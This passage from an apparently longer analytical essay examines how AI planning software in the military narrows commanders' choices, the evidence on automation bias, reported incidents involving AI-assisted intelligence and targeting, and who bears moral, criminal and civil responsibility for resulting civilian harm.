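|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Drops reports more than 12 hours old | 90 reports on a map | A driver's warning, 14 hours old, that a culvert on the northern road is cracking |
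| Omitting options | Treats the time of the attack as fixed | Plans that arrive before dawn | A plan to postpone the attack and drive in daylight |
| Ranking options | Scores 40 drafts and keeps the best three | Three plans, in order | The other 37, including every plan for the southern road |
| Choosing defaults | Counts a percentage point of risk as one hour, and preselects the top plan | A highlighted plan with its orders already written | The exchange rate and who set it |
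| Setting the pace | Gives the commander ten minutes | A countdown | That the trucks could leave three hours later and still arrive in time |

All three plans on the screen use the northern road and differ only in the escort. They score 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 (lower is better). The program discarded the best plan for the southern road because it scored 6.5. A commander who counts each point of risk as two hours would have preferred that plan, but can now choose only among the three escorts. A shortlist containing the best plan for each road would have kept it without giving the commander more to read.

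The defaults narrow the choice further. Approving the highlighted plan takes one click, while changing the route means writing new orders, which takes twenty minutes. With ten minutes left, the highlighted plan is the only one that can go out in time.

The driver's warning is the hardest thing to recover. A 12-hour limit makes sense for reports of enemy tanks, because tanks move, but it makes very little sense for reports of cracks in concrete. A commander who knew that the program had hidden 510 reports could search them, but would first need a reason to think about culverts.

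In a real war, leaders set much of the pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or 32 officers working one eight-hour shift each. A large headquarters could arrange that, and it could also review many fixed targets before a war begins.

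But the software appeals partly because it needs fewer people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people, using only 20. Some of the people in a larger cell might notice things that a smaller team would miss.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. An officer with a list to approve is in a poor position to raise the separate question of whether hitting more targets would win the war.

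### Distributed agency

It is hard to say who chose the northern road. A developer set the exchange rate, an integrator set the 12-hour limit, the program discarded the alternatives and the commander approved the plan. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, describes agency in such settings as distributed between people and machines. Agency here means roughly the ability to notice what matters, choose and act on the choice. Software can share in it without having desires, because it changes what the people around it can notice and choose.

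On this account, asking what each person could have changed is more useful than counting the humans in the loop. The commander could have changed the escort, and the integrator could have changed the time limit months earlier, without knowing about any culvert.

Staff officers have always narrowed commanders' choices too, and one who leaves the southern road off a slide can narrow them as much as a program does. But the commander can ask that officer why the road was left out, while a program may keep no record of why it discarded a plan. A program's default can also affect every headquarters that installs it, rather than just the one where a particular officer works.

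### The West Point experiment

Approvers may defer to the machine even when an error is visible on the screen. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

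Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

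The main results come from easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and cadets 3.9 per cent. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, the researchers estimated that members of the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, less than half as often.

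Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is right. It was 44.4 per cent among cadets and 45.1 per cent among the public, although the researchers had expected less of it among cadets.

That result is probably a poor measure of distrust. According to the paper, it counts only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easy rounds should have included AI advice of any kind, and the table has 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

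Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the higher rate as well-calibrated trust. But they assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right.

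The experiment can't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public also took the test before AI tools became common. The researchers adjusted for the practice scores and argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

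There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military, but measuring trust does not show whether someone would catch an error. They call for tests on mid-career officers, who may respond differently.

The experiment tested only wrong advice that people could see. For planning, its largest gap is that it did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. The convoy commander would make such an error by never asking about the southern road. Reliable software may make these errors more likely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

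### A bad plan at the Army War College

Staff exercises are closer to real planning than tests with aircraft silhouettes, but they are much harder to measure. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using the model, Donovan. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. The plan it produced looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this thirty minutes into play, but one still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost. Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

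On 1 July, students on a course for Army strategists drafted American policy for an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they didn't just copy it. But like the model, they left out Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. This exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Much writing about China mentions Taiwan, the students missed it too, and the article describes no attempt to ask the model what was missing. GPT-4o is also old by current standards. The exercise better supports the narrower conclusion that a person and a program can miss the same thing, and that someone outside the team may notice it.

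The authors call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Teams without AI also cling to bad first plans, and nobody counted how often. Even so, it would take almost no effort to follow one of their recommendations, that staffs think about a problem before they ask the model. A commander who had written down "two roads" before opening the program would at least notice that all three plans used the same one.

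### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war because of a false intelligence report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Military planes were already in the air, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

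The incident has not been officially confirmed, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. Other accounts, including *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting, so they are not independent evidence. CNN did not report what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

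If the sources are right, both software and people failed. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, the analyst put its answer in a report, and the officials above the analyst prepared an operation before anyone found the error. It's unclear whether the data also contributed, because a misleading cargo list could have fooled a person too.

Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody has explained how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. The analyst may have checked the answer against a second source that was also wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

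An officer further up the chain of command is in an even worse position, because a chatbot's guess looks the same as an analyst's finding unless the report marks which sentences came from the chatbot. The approver can ask how the analyst knows what the cargo is, but can do so without any downside only before the planes take off.

### The strike on the Minab school

Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February, killing at least 157 people, most of them children, and wounding at least 95, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, the American broadcaster KEYT reported. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

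Strong evidence indicates that the United States carried out the strike, although it had not formally accepted responsibility by late September. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Washington Post (2026) reported that Israel denied any role, and cited a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault.

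Several news organisations, relying largely on officials they did not name, agree that the outdated entry in the target database played a central part.

People had chances to correct this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. This may help explain why an entry for a supposed naval site was out of date. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

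The role of AI is disputed. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, the Pentagon says Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. But Bloomberg's account of the unreleased review lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Erfan relayed that account under a headline that blamed AI alone.

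The public evidence suggests that the error came from outdated data that people failed to correct or recheck. Nothing published shows that a model mistook the school for a base or put it on the target list. AI may still have contributed if it helped commanders strike 1,000 targets in a day and so left less time to check each one, or if it led analysts to think that someone or something had already checked. Either would be overreliance, a failure in how people used the software.

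The Pentagon's findings could settle how much this mattered. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish them, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. As of mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

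The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still can't correct the official databases.

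These changes give approvers warnings they may have lacked on 28 February. They also create a new risk, because an officer who gets used to the warnings may assume that a target without one is safe to strike. That would be an error of omission, and the West Point experiment doesn't show how often trained officers make such errors.

### When does final approval work?

People sometimes stop a machine's mistake at the last step. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report it as an attack. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, far fewer than he would have expected in a real first strike. Officials also stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, if CNN's sources are right.

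People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Famous cases can't show how often final approval works, because nobody hears about most of the bad plans that people approved or the good ones they refused. A headquarters would need to know how many dangerous plans its approvers stop, how many sound ones they reject, and what follows from each refusal. If, for example, 20 of 1,000 plans are dangerously wrong, and approvers stop 8 of those but also reject 49 sound ones, then about six out of seven refusals are mistakes. Those mistakes are well worth accepting if each one delays a strike on a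 building by an hour and a correct refusal saves a school. They may be far too dangerous for a ship under missile attack, which is why Santoro prefers to exercise judgement at the design stage.

The time available to review a plan depends partly on the target. A missile launcher may move within minutes, but a building will usually still be there tomorrow. A headquarters can set a longer minimum review time for fixed targets and supply plans, and keep short countdowns for cases where delay would lead to deaths.

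Giving the person who approves a plan more time helps little unless they also have independent information. Suppose the software misses an error 10 times in 100, and a person with separate sources misses it 30 times in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 3 times in 100, but if the person sees only the software's map, both miss it nearly 10 times in 100. Repeated reviews of the Minab building added very little because staff kept using old imagery. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the town would have been a better check.

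Training should let people see the software fail. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training before using them for real operations. A headquarters could go further by secretly planting errors in the lists of plans used in its exercises and counting how many the approvers catch. Some errors should be visible in a plan, such as a truck that runs out of fuel. Others should be omissions, where every listed plan is sound but the best one is missing, because these are harder to notice.

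The approver also needs a real option to refuse. If approving the northern road takes one click, but refusing it requires a written explanation and leaves the battalion without ammunition, most commanders will approve it. The program could instead keep a plan for the southern road ready, with its orders written, and show the latest time at which the trucks can leave. The commander would then have three hours to find out about the culvert and could still send the convoy by the southern road if there was a problem.

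## Who answers for a harmful plan?

An approver with little time and no independent information can approve a harmful plan without doing anything obviously wrong. The people it hurts will still want to know who is to blame and who will compensate them. The answer may involve people who worked on the software years apart and never met.

### Shells on a village

Suppose a contractor's engineer writes an enemy template for a planning program six years before a war. The border villages have been empty since an earlier conflict, and the likely enemy's field manual tells gunners to hide in them. So the engineer makes the program place unseen artillery in empty villages, and writes in the handover notes that staff should check this rule every year.

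Two years later, families begin to move back. A year before the war, an army intelligence analyst notices them and sees that the enemy now keeps its guns in woods. The analyst reports both facts to the integrators who maintain the program at headquarters. A new template would need four months of accreditation, so the integrators' manager puts it off until the next release. While connecting the program to a new map display, the integrators drop the dashed outline that marked estimated positions. A general then approves the program for use.

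In the second week of the war, a battalion comes under shellfire at night. The program recommends shelling a battery in one of the villages. The duty officer sees a solid red symbol, a population of zero and a six-minute countdown, and approves the plan. The village has no battery, and the 40 shells kill 31 residents.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The rule was true when written, but could go out of date | The code, by adding an expiry date |
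| Analyst | Families had returned and the guns had moved | Nothing in the program |
| Integrators' manager | The template was out of date | The template, or whether the program used it |
| General | The program had passed its tests | The conditions of use |
| Duty officer | What the screen showed | The fire order, for six minutes |

The analyst knew more than anyone else involved but had the least power to change the plan. The duty officer could have saved everyone in the village, but the officer's map showed it as empty.

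### Five kinds of responsibility

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whatever a court decides. Criminal guilt requires proof that a particular person committed a defined crime, usually with intent or knowledge. Civil liability is a duty to pay for harm, which courts can impose for carelessness and on weaker proof than a criminal conviction requires. State responsibility is a country's duty to make amends for breaking international law. The army also owes the relatives an explanation of why the shells fell, even if nobody committed a crime.

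In a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, Devitt sets out conditions for moral blame. A person's action must have been faulty and contributed significantly to the harm. The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to choose. Someone who foresees harm and does nothing is reckless, and someone who never considers a probable harm is negligent. Ignorance is an excuse unless the person caused it.

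Under these conditions, the duty officer has a good excuse. The engineer's rule helped cause the deaths, but it was accurate when written and came with a warning. The manager is the strongest candidate for blame because they received the analyst's report and had the power to act on it. The strength of the case against the manager depends on details such as whether the report was headed "people living in target villages" or "template revision 7", and how many other requests were waiting.

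### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that certain machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, if a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does.

A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. No one could remove all such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias thought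 society would not give up machines like this, and so would have to change its moral practice and its laws.

Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the buyer that this could happen, or if the machine really chooses for itself. Blaming the commander treats the aircraft like artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts that some shells will miss. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

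Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but cannot fully answer for what they do. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the dead, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, except where the human relies on an AI system's judgement. For example, a fighter pilot may see icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The duty officer in the village case is in much the same position. Drinkall notes that the gap is now a central concern about military decision support too.

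But the village case doesn't fit the gap as Matthias described it. He excluded programs built on explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct those at any time. The enemy template is such a rule, and the manager had been told it was wrong. The argument would be stronger if a language model had placed the battery in the village and nobody could find out why. Even then, a model whose settings stay fixed during use is easier to test than Matthias's lift. If the army never tested how the model treats inhabited villages, the placement may have been predictable.

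### Replies to the argument

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance by signing a "blank check". If the general signed one for the planning program, the relatives would at least know who had accepted responsibility. But volunteering for blame doesn't make a person deserve it, and no criminal court could convict someone on the basis of the signature. The practical benefit would come before any harm occurred, because a general who had signed would have a strong reason to ask for the list of known faults.

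*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as flawed in principle, because it is incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions and yet is beyond blame for them. If the machine isn't really deciding, responsibility has to lie with the people and institutions behind it. This seems right for a template, which decides nothing, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame among five people.

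*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on the use of robot swarms in emergencies, lists several responsibility gaps, including cases where people cannot explain a decision to others and cases where public bodies give citizens no explanation. Another is a gap in active responsibility, where no human is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm. This gap describes the months before the shelling well. The analyst knew about the danger but could not prevent it. The duty officer had the means to prevent it but did not know about it. The manager had both the knowledge and the means, but was motivated to keep to a release schedule.

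Merely talking about responsibility gaps carries a political danger. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that splitting responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders can become a way of evading it. Each of the five people in the village case could truthfully say that the deaths would not have happened without the other four. That is a poor excuse for the manager, who could have avoided their own part whatever the others did.

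### The officer who approved the plan

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. The duty officer aimed at a battery that was not there. An honest mistake like this normally rules out the crime, because the officer did not intend to attack civilians. A separate crime covers attacks that the attacker knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the officer's screen showed a population of zero.

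Some courts have set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor would then have to show that the officer knew of a serious risk of hitting civilians and went ahead anyway. That case would be much stronger if the officer had seen lit windows in a drone picture on the next screen.

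National military law goes further and can punish carelessness alone. American service members, for example, can face a court-martial for negligently failing in their duties. The prosecution would have to identify a check that the officer had a duty to make and could have made in six minutes. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and what is feasible depends on the time and information available. The integrators' design choices had reduced both, which makes the officer's defence easier.

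### The general

Commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the subordinates were under the commander's effective control and committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the "should have known" standard for military commanders is deliberately broader than the court's usual one.

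In the village case, the prosecution fails before reaching that question. If the duty officer committed no crime, the general can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. The program can't have committed a crime either, because software cannot form criminal intent.

*Democratic Accountability* also describes a problem of timing. The general authorised the program months before the attack and can deny knowing anything about this particular strike. A court-martial could ask whether a careful general would have authorised the program without seeing its list of unfinished repairs. The charge would then be the general's own negligence, which usually carries a much lighter penalty than a war crime.

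The answer could change a lot if two earlier strikes had killed people in villages listed as empty and both reports had reached the general. Officers who knew of those strikes and kept approving similar ones might be reckless. The general would have had clear notice, and switching off the template would have been an obvious precaution.

### The engineer

A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineer finished the template six years before the conflict began. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, specialists in the law of war, examined this difficulty in a 2014 article on the developers of autonomous weapons. Developers can greatly influence what a weapon does, but they usually work in peacetime, when the law of war crimes doesn't apply. Charging the engineer as an accomplice would not help much, because the Rome Statute's rule on assistance requires an accomplice to act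 for the purpose of making a crime easier, and the engineer's purpose was to find artillery.

Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, argues that programmers' control over a system can continue while it is in use, and that they may be criminally responsible for harm that follows from risks they could foresee and manage. The engineer foresaw that the rule could go out of date, but warning the army was a reasonable response, and someone else decided to ignore the warning.

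The timing defence is weaker for modern software, because developers usually keep updating it after delivery. If the contractor had sent monthly updates during the war, each containing the same template, its staff would have been acting during the conflict. If they had also seen the analyst's report, a prosecutor could use what they knew in the week of the shelling instead of what one engineer believed six years earlier, but intent would still be very hard to prove.

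### The contractor

In an ordinary negligence case, the relatives would have to show that the contractor owed them a duty of care and caused the deaths by failing to meet it. American law also gives military suppliers strong protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash. His family argued that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

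The handover notes would help the contractor show that it gave the warning. It is less clear that the government approved the rule about empty villages. If army officers had examined the rule and accepted it, the defence would probably succeed. If an engineer had picked it as a default and the army had signed for the whole product without noticing, the relatives could argue that the government never approved the rule, which could make the contractor easier to sue.

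Foreign relatives face a further obstacle. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, families sued both the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against in combat, and that this also protected the companies. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, for instance to contractors who broke the military's instructions.

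The army could sue the contractor for breach of contract if the contractor had failed to deliver something the army ordered, but in this case the contractor delivered exactly what was ordered.

### The state

Under international law, a country's armed forces are an organ of the state, so their acts count as the state's own, and nobody has to find a guilty individual first. *Democratic Accountability* uses this rule to hold the state responsible for the decision to authorise a system, whatever happens between authorisation and attack.

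The other side must still prove that the state broke a rule. A reasonable mistake may not be a breach, so the case would depend on whether the army did everything feasible to verify the target. It can be much easier to show that an institution was careless than that any one person in it was. The duty officer had no way to check the village in six minutes, but the army had a year, and the answer was already in its queue of repair requests. Lawyers could dispute whether a state knows everything that its employees know. It would still be awkward for the army to argue that checking was impossible, as it would be in the Minab case, where an analyst had also noticed the change.

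A successful claim could bring an apology, compensation and a promise to fix the program. The victims' government normally has to bring the claim, and international courts can hear it only if both states have accepted their authority. Relatives who sue on their own usually face the immunity states have in each other's courts. American law on claims against the government also excludes harm from combat and harm suffered abroad. Armies sometimes pay relatives after such deaths without admitting fault, and those payments may be all the relatives ever get.

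Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. The idea would also suit planning software, because states would compensate victims' relatives without anyone having to decide how much a design choice, such as leaving out a dashed line, contributed to the harm.

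### Why integrators are easy to overlook

The integrators made two of the most important choices in the village case. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes this group as in a "sandwich position" between developers and users. It includes project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and screen design specialists, and it has to understand both developers and users, who may know very little about each other. The article is about decisions to go to war rather than battlefield plans, but integrators hold the same position in both.

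Few people notice integrators while everything works. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", as Müller and colleagues observed in a 2025 draft. Neither phrase fits the missing outline, because the engineer had designed a map that distinguished guesses from sightings, and the duty officer read the new map correctly.

In 2025, for example, senior American officials discussed strikes on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. An official's phone had saved a journalist's number under someone else's name after an automatic contact suggestion, so the journalist ended up in the chat. The app's encryption worked, but Müller and colleagues argue that trained integrators would have spotted the danger of planning an operation on ordinary phones with a public app.

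An integrator's negligence is hard to establish in law because there is no agreed standard of good work. Müller and colleagues point out that users of a code know what they want from it, and that it has failed if the enemy reads the message. Users of software that advises on war want "the right advice", which is much harder to check afterwards. Removing the outline is easier to judge than postponing one update among hundreds, since most people would agree that a map should distinguish a guess from a sighting.

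The legal route also depends on who employs the integration manager. If the manager is an army officer, military law applies, including the offence of neglecting a duty. If the manager works for a second contractor, the army may be able to do little more than end the contract, even if the decision was the same.

### Punishing the last person in the chain

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, called a common result of such accidents a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

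Devitt expects the same in war. Society wants someone to be accountable and will probably punish operators, while the people who build and maintain the software face little scrutiny. Devitt bases this prediction on past accidents and on how militaries explain civilian deaths, not on a count of who gets punished. Devitt calls such operators "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers in an impossible position, who may afterwards suffer lasting guilt. Bad apples, by contrast, commit war crimes deliberately, and mad apples have lost the ability to make sound decisions.

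The chapter relies partly on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that an armed force's own rules, training and procedures regularly produce. Militaries tend to explain these deaths as accidents or blame a few bad soldiers, so they do not change the procedures. The village deaths are of this kind, because the program would have placed a battery in any village on its list.

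Devitt suggests two ways to find such problems early. One is to interview operators about how they reach critical decisions, with added questions about what they feel responsible for. The other is to assess the software as a workplace hazard, as a factory would assess a machine. A few interviews might well have shown that duty officers took every solid symbol for a confirmed sighting.

Sparing operators all blame would give them less reason to check the software's plan against the drone picture beside it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Santoro argues that everyone in the chain is accountable, but to different degrees. Military law already distinguishes between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would be less accountable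 than one who ignored a known fault.

Under Santoro's scheme, the manager in the village case would probably be found negligent, the general would receive some criticism, the duty officer would be judged to have made an honest mistake, and the engineer and the analyst would face no penalty. That seems fair to each of them, but it may not seem fair to the relatives, who would see only one career damaged after 31 deaths. The scheme also needs new law or contract terms to work fully, because a court-martial seldom has power over a civilian engineer and has none over a company.

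### The records a court would need

Every route depends on showing who knew what and when. The army would need to keep at least these records:

| Record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Each version of the template, with dates and signatures | Whether the army approved the rule or merely received it |
| The analyst's report, and a log of who opened it | What the integrators knew |
| Test results and the list of known faults | What the general knew, or could have asked for |
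| An exact copy of the approval screen | What the duty officer could see |
| The plans that the program discarded | Whether a safer option existed |
| Times of each click, message and shot | Whether there was time for another check |

If the software uses a language model, the army would also have to save the model version, the full request, any standing instructions and the answer, because the model's answers vary.

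Investigators can rerun saved software, which they cannot do with a human staff. If they repeat the night's planning 100 times with an up-to-date template and the program chooses the village only 5 times, that is good evidence that the old template caused the strike. They could also show the original plan, with the dashed outline restored, to 100 other officers. If 40 hold fire, the outline mattered, but a civil court that asks whether it would more likely than not have prevented the deaths would have to answer no. Faults in a display can therefore be harder to sue over than faults in a rule, even when both result from the same degree of carelessness.

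Secrecy may keep all of this from the relatives. *Democratic Accountability*, which deals mainly with cyber operations, examines whether the legal powers of existing oversight bodies cover the records of such authorisations, and what extending those powers would take. An inspector with security clearance could examine the approval screen and publish a short finding without revealing the rest of the template. Someone other than the integrators should also hold the records, because otherwise the integrators would be keeping the evidence against themselves.

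### What do current rules and negotiations add?

In its comments on decision support, the ICRC insists that individuals and their commanders remain responsible for legal judgements and cannot pass that responsibility to a computer program. It admits that the way these systems work may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. It recommends that users be able to understand a program's output, challenge it, and check it against another source. A second source of information about the village would have saved the people in it. The recommendations create no new offence, but they could influence a court's view of what a careful army does.

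Governments are negotiating over autonomous weapons in a different forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, its member states told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument on such weapons during 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

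The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered-down, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, the experts now have to produce a text, but states can still make it voluntary.

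Most planning software will probably fall outside that text. In a United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate summarised the draft description under discussion by the experts as covering systems that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. The program in the village case identified and selected a target, but a person ordered the fire. If the headquarters had connected the program to the guns and removed the approval step, the combined system would fit the description.

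Lists of targets are a harder case. In another United Nations transcript, the experts' chair said he understood "specific group of targets" in the draft to mean a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that instead picks its own targets from a general category still counts as autonomous. But software may compile a list of twenty targets, which an officer approves as a block before sending it to drones that attack without further orders. The draft, as the chair explained it, does not make clear whether the officer has determined that group or merely accepted it.

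National rules leave similar room for doubt. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, sees a gap in the Pentagon's rules for AI that helps to develop targets. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he proposes requiring meaningful human control at several stages, covering the development, selection and engagement of targets, instead of asking whether a human is "in the loop". Under such a rule, an investigator could ask what control the army had over the list of empty villages during the year before the duty officer saw it.
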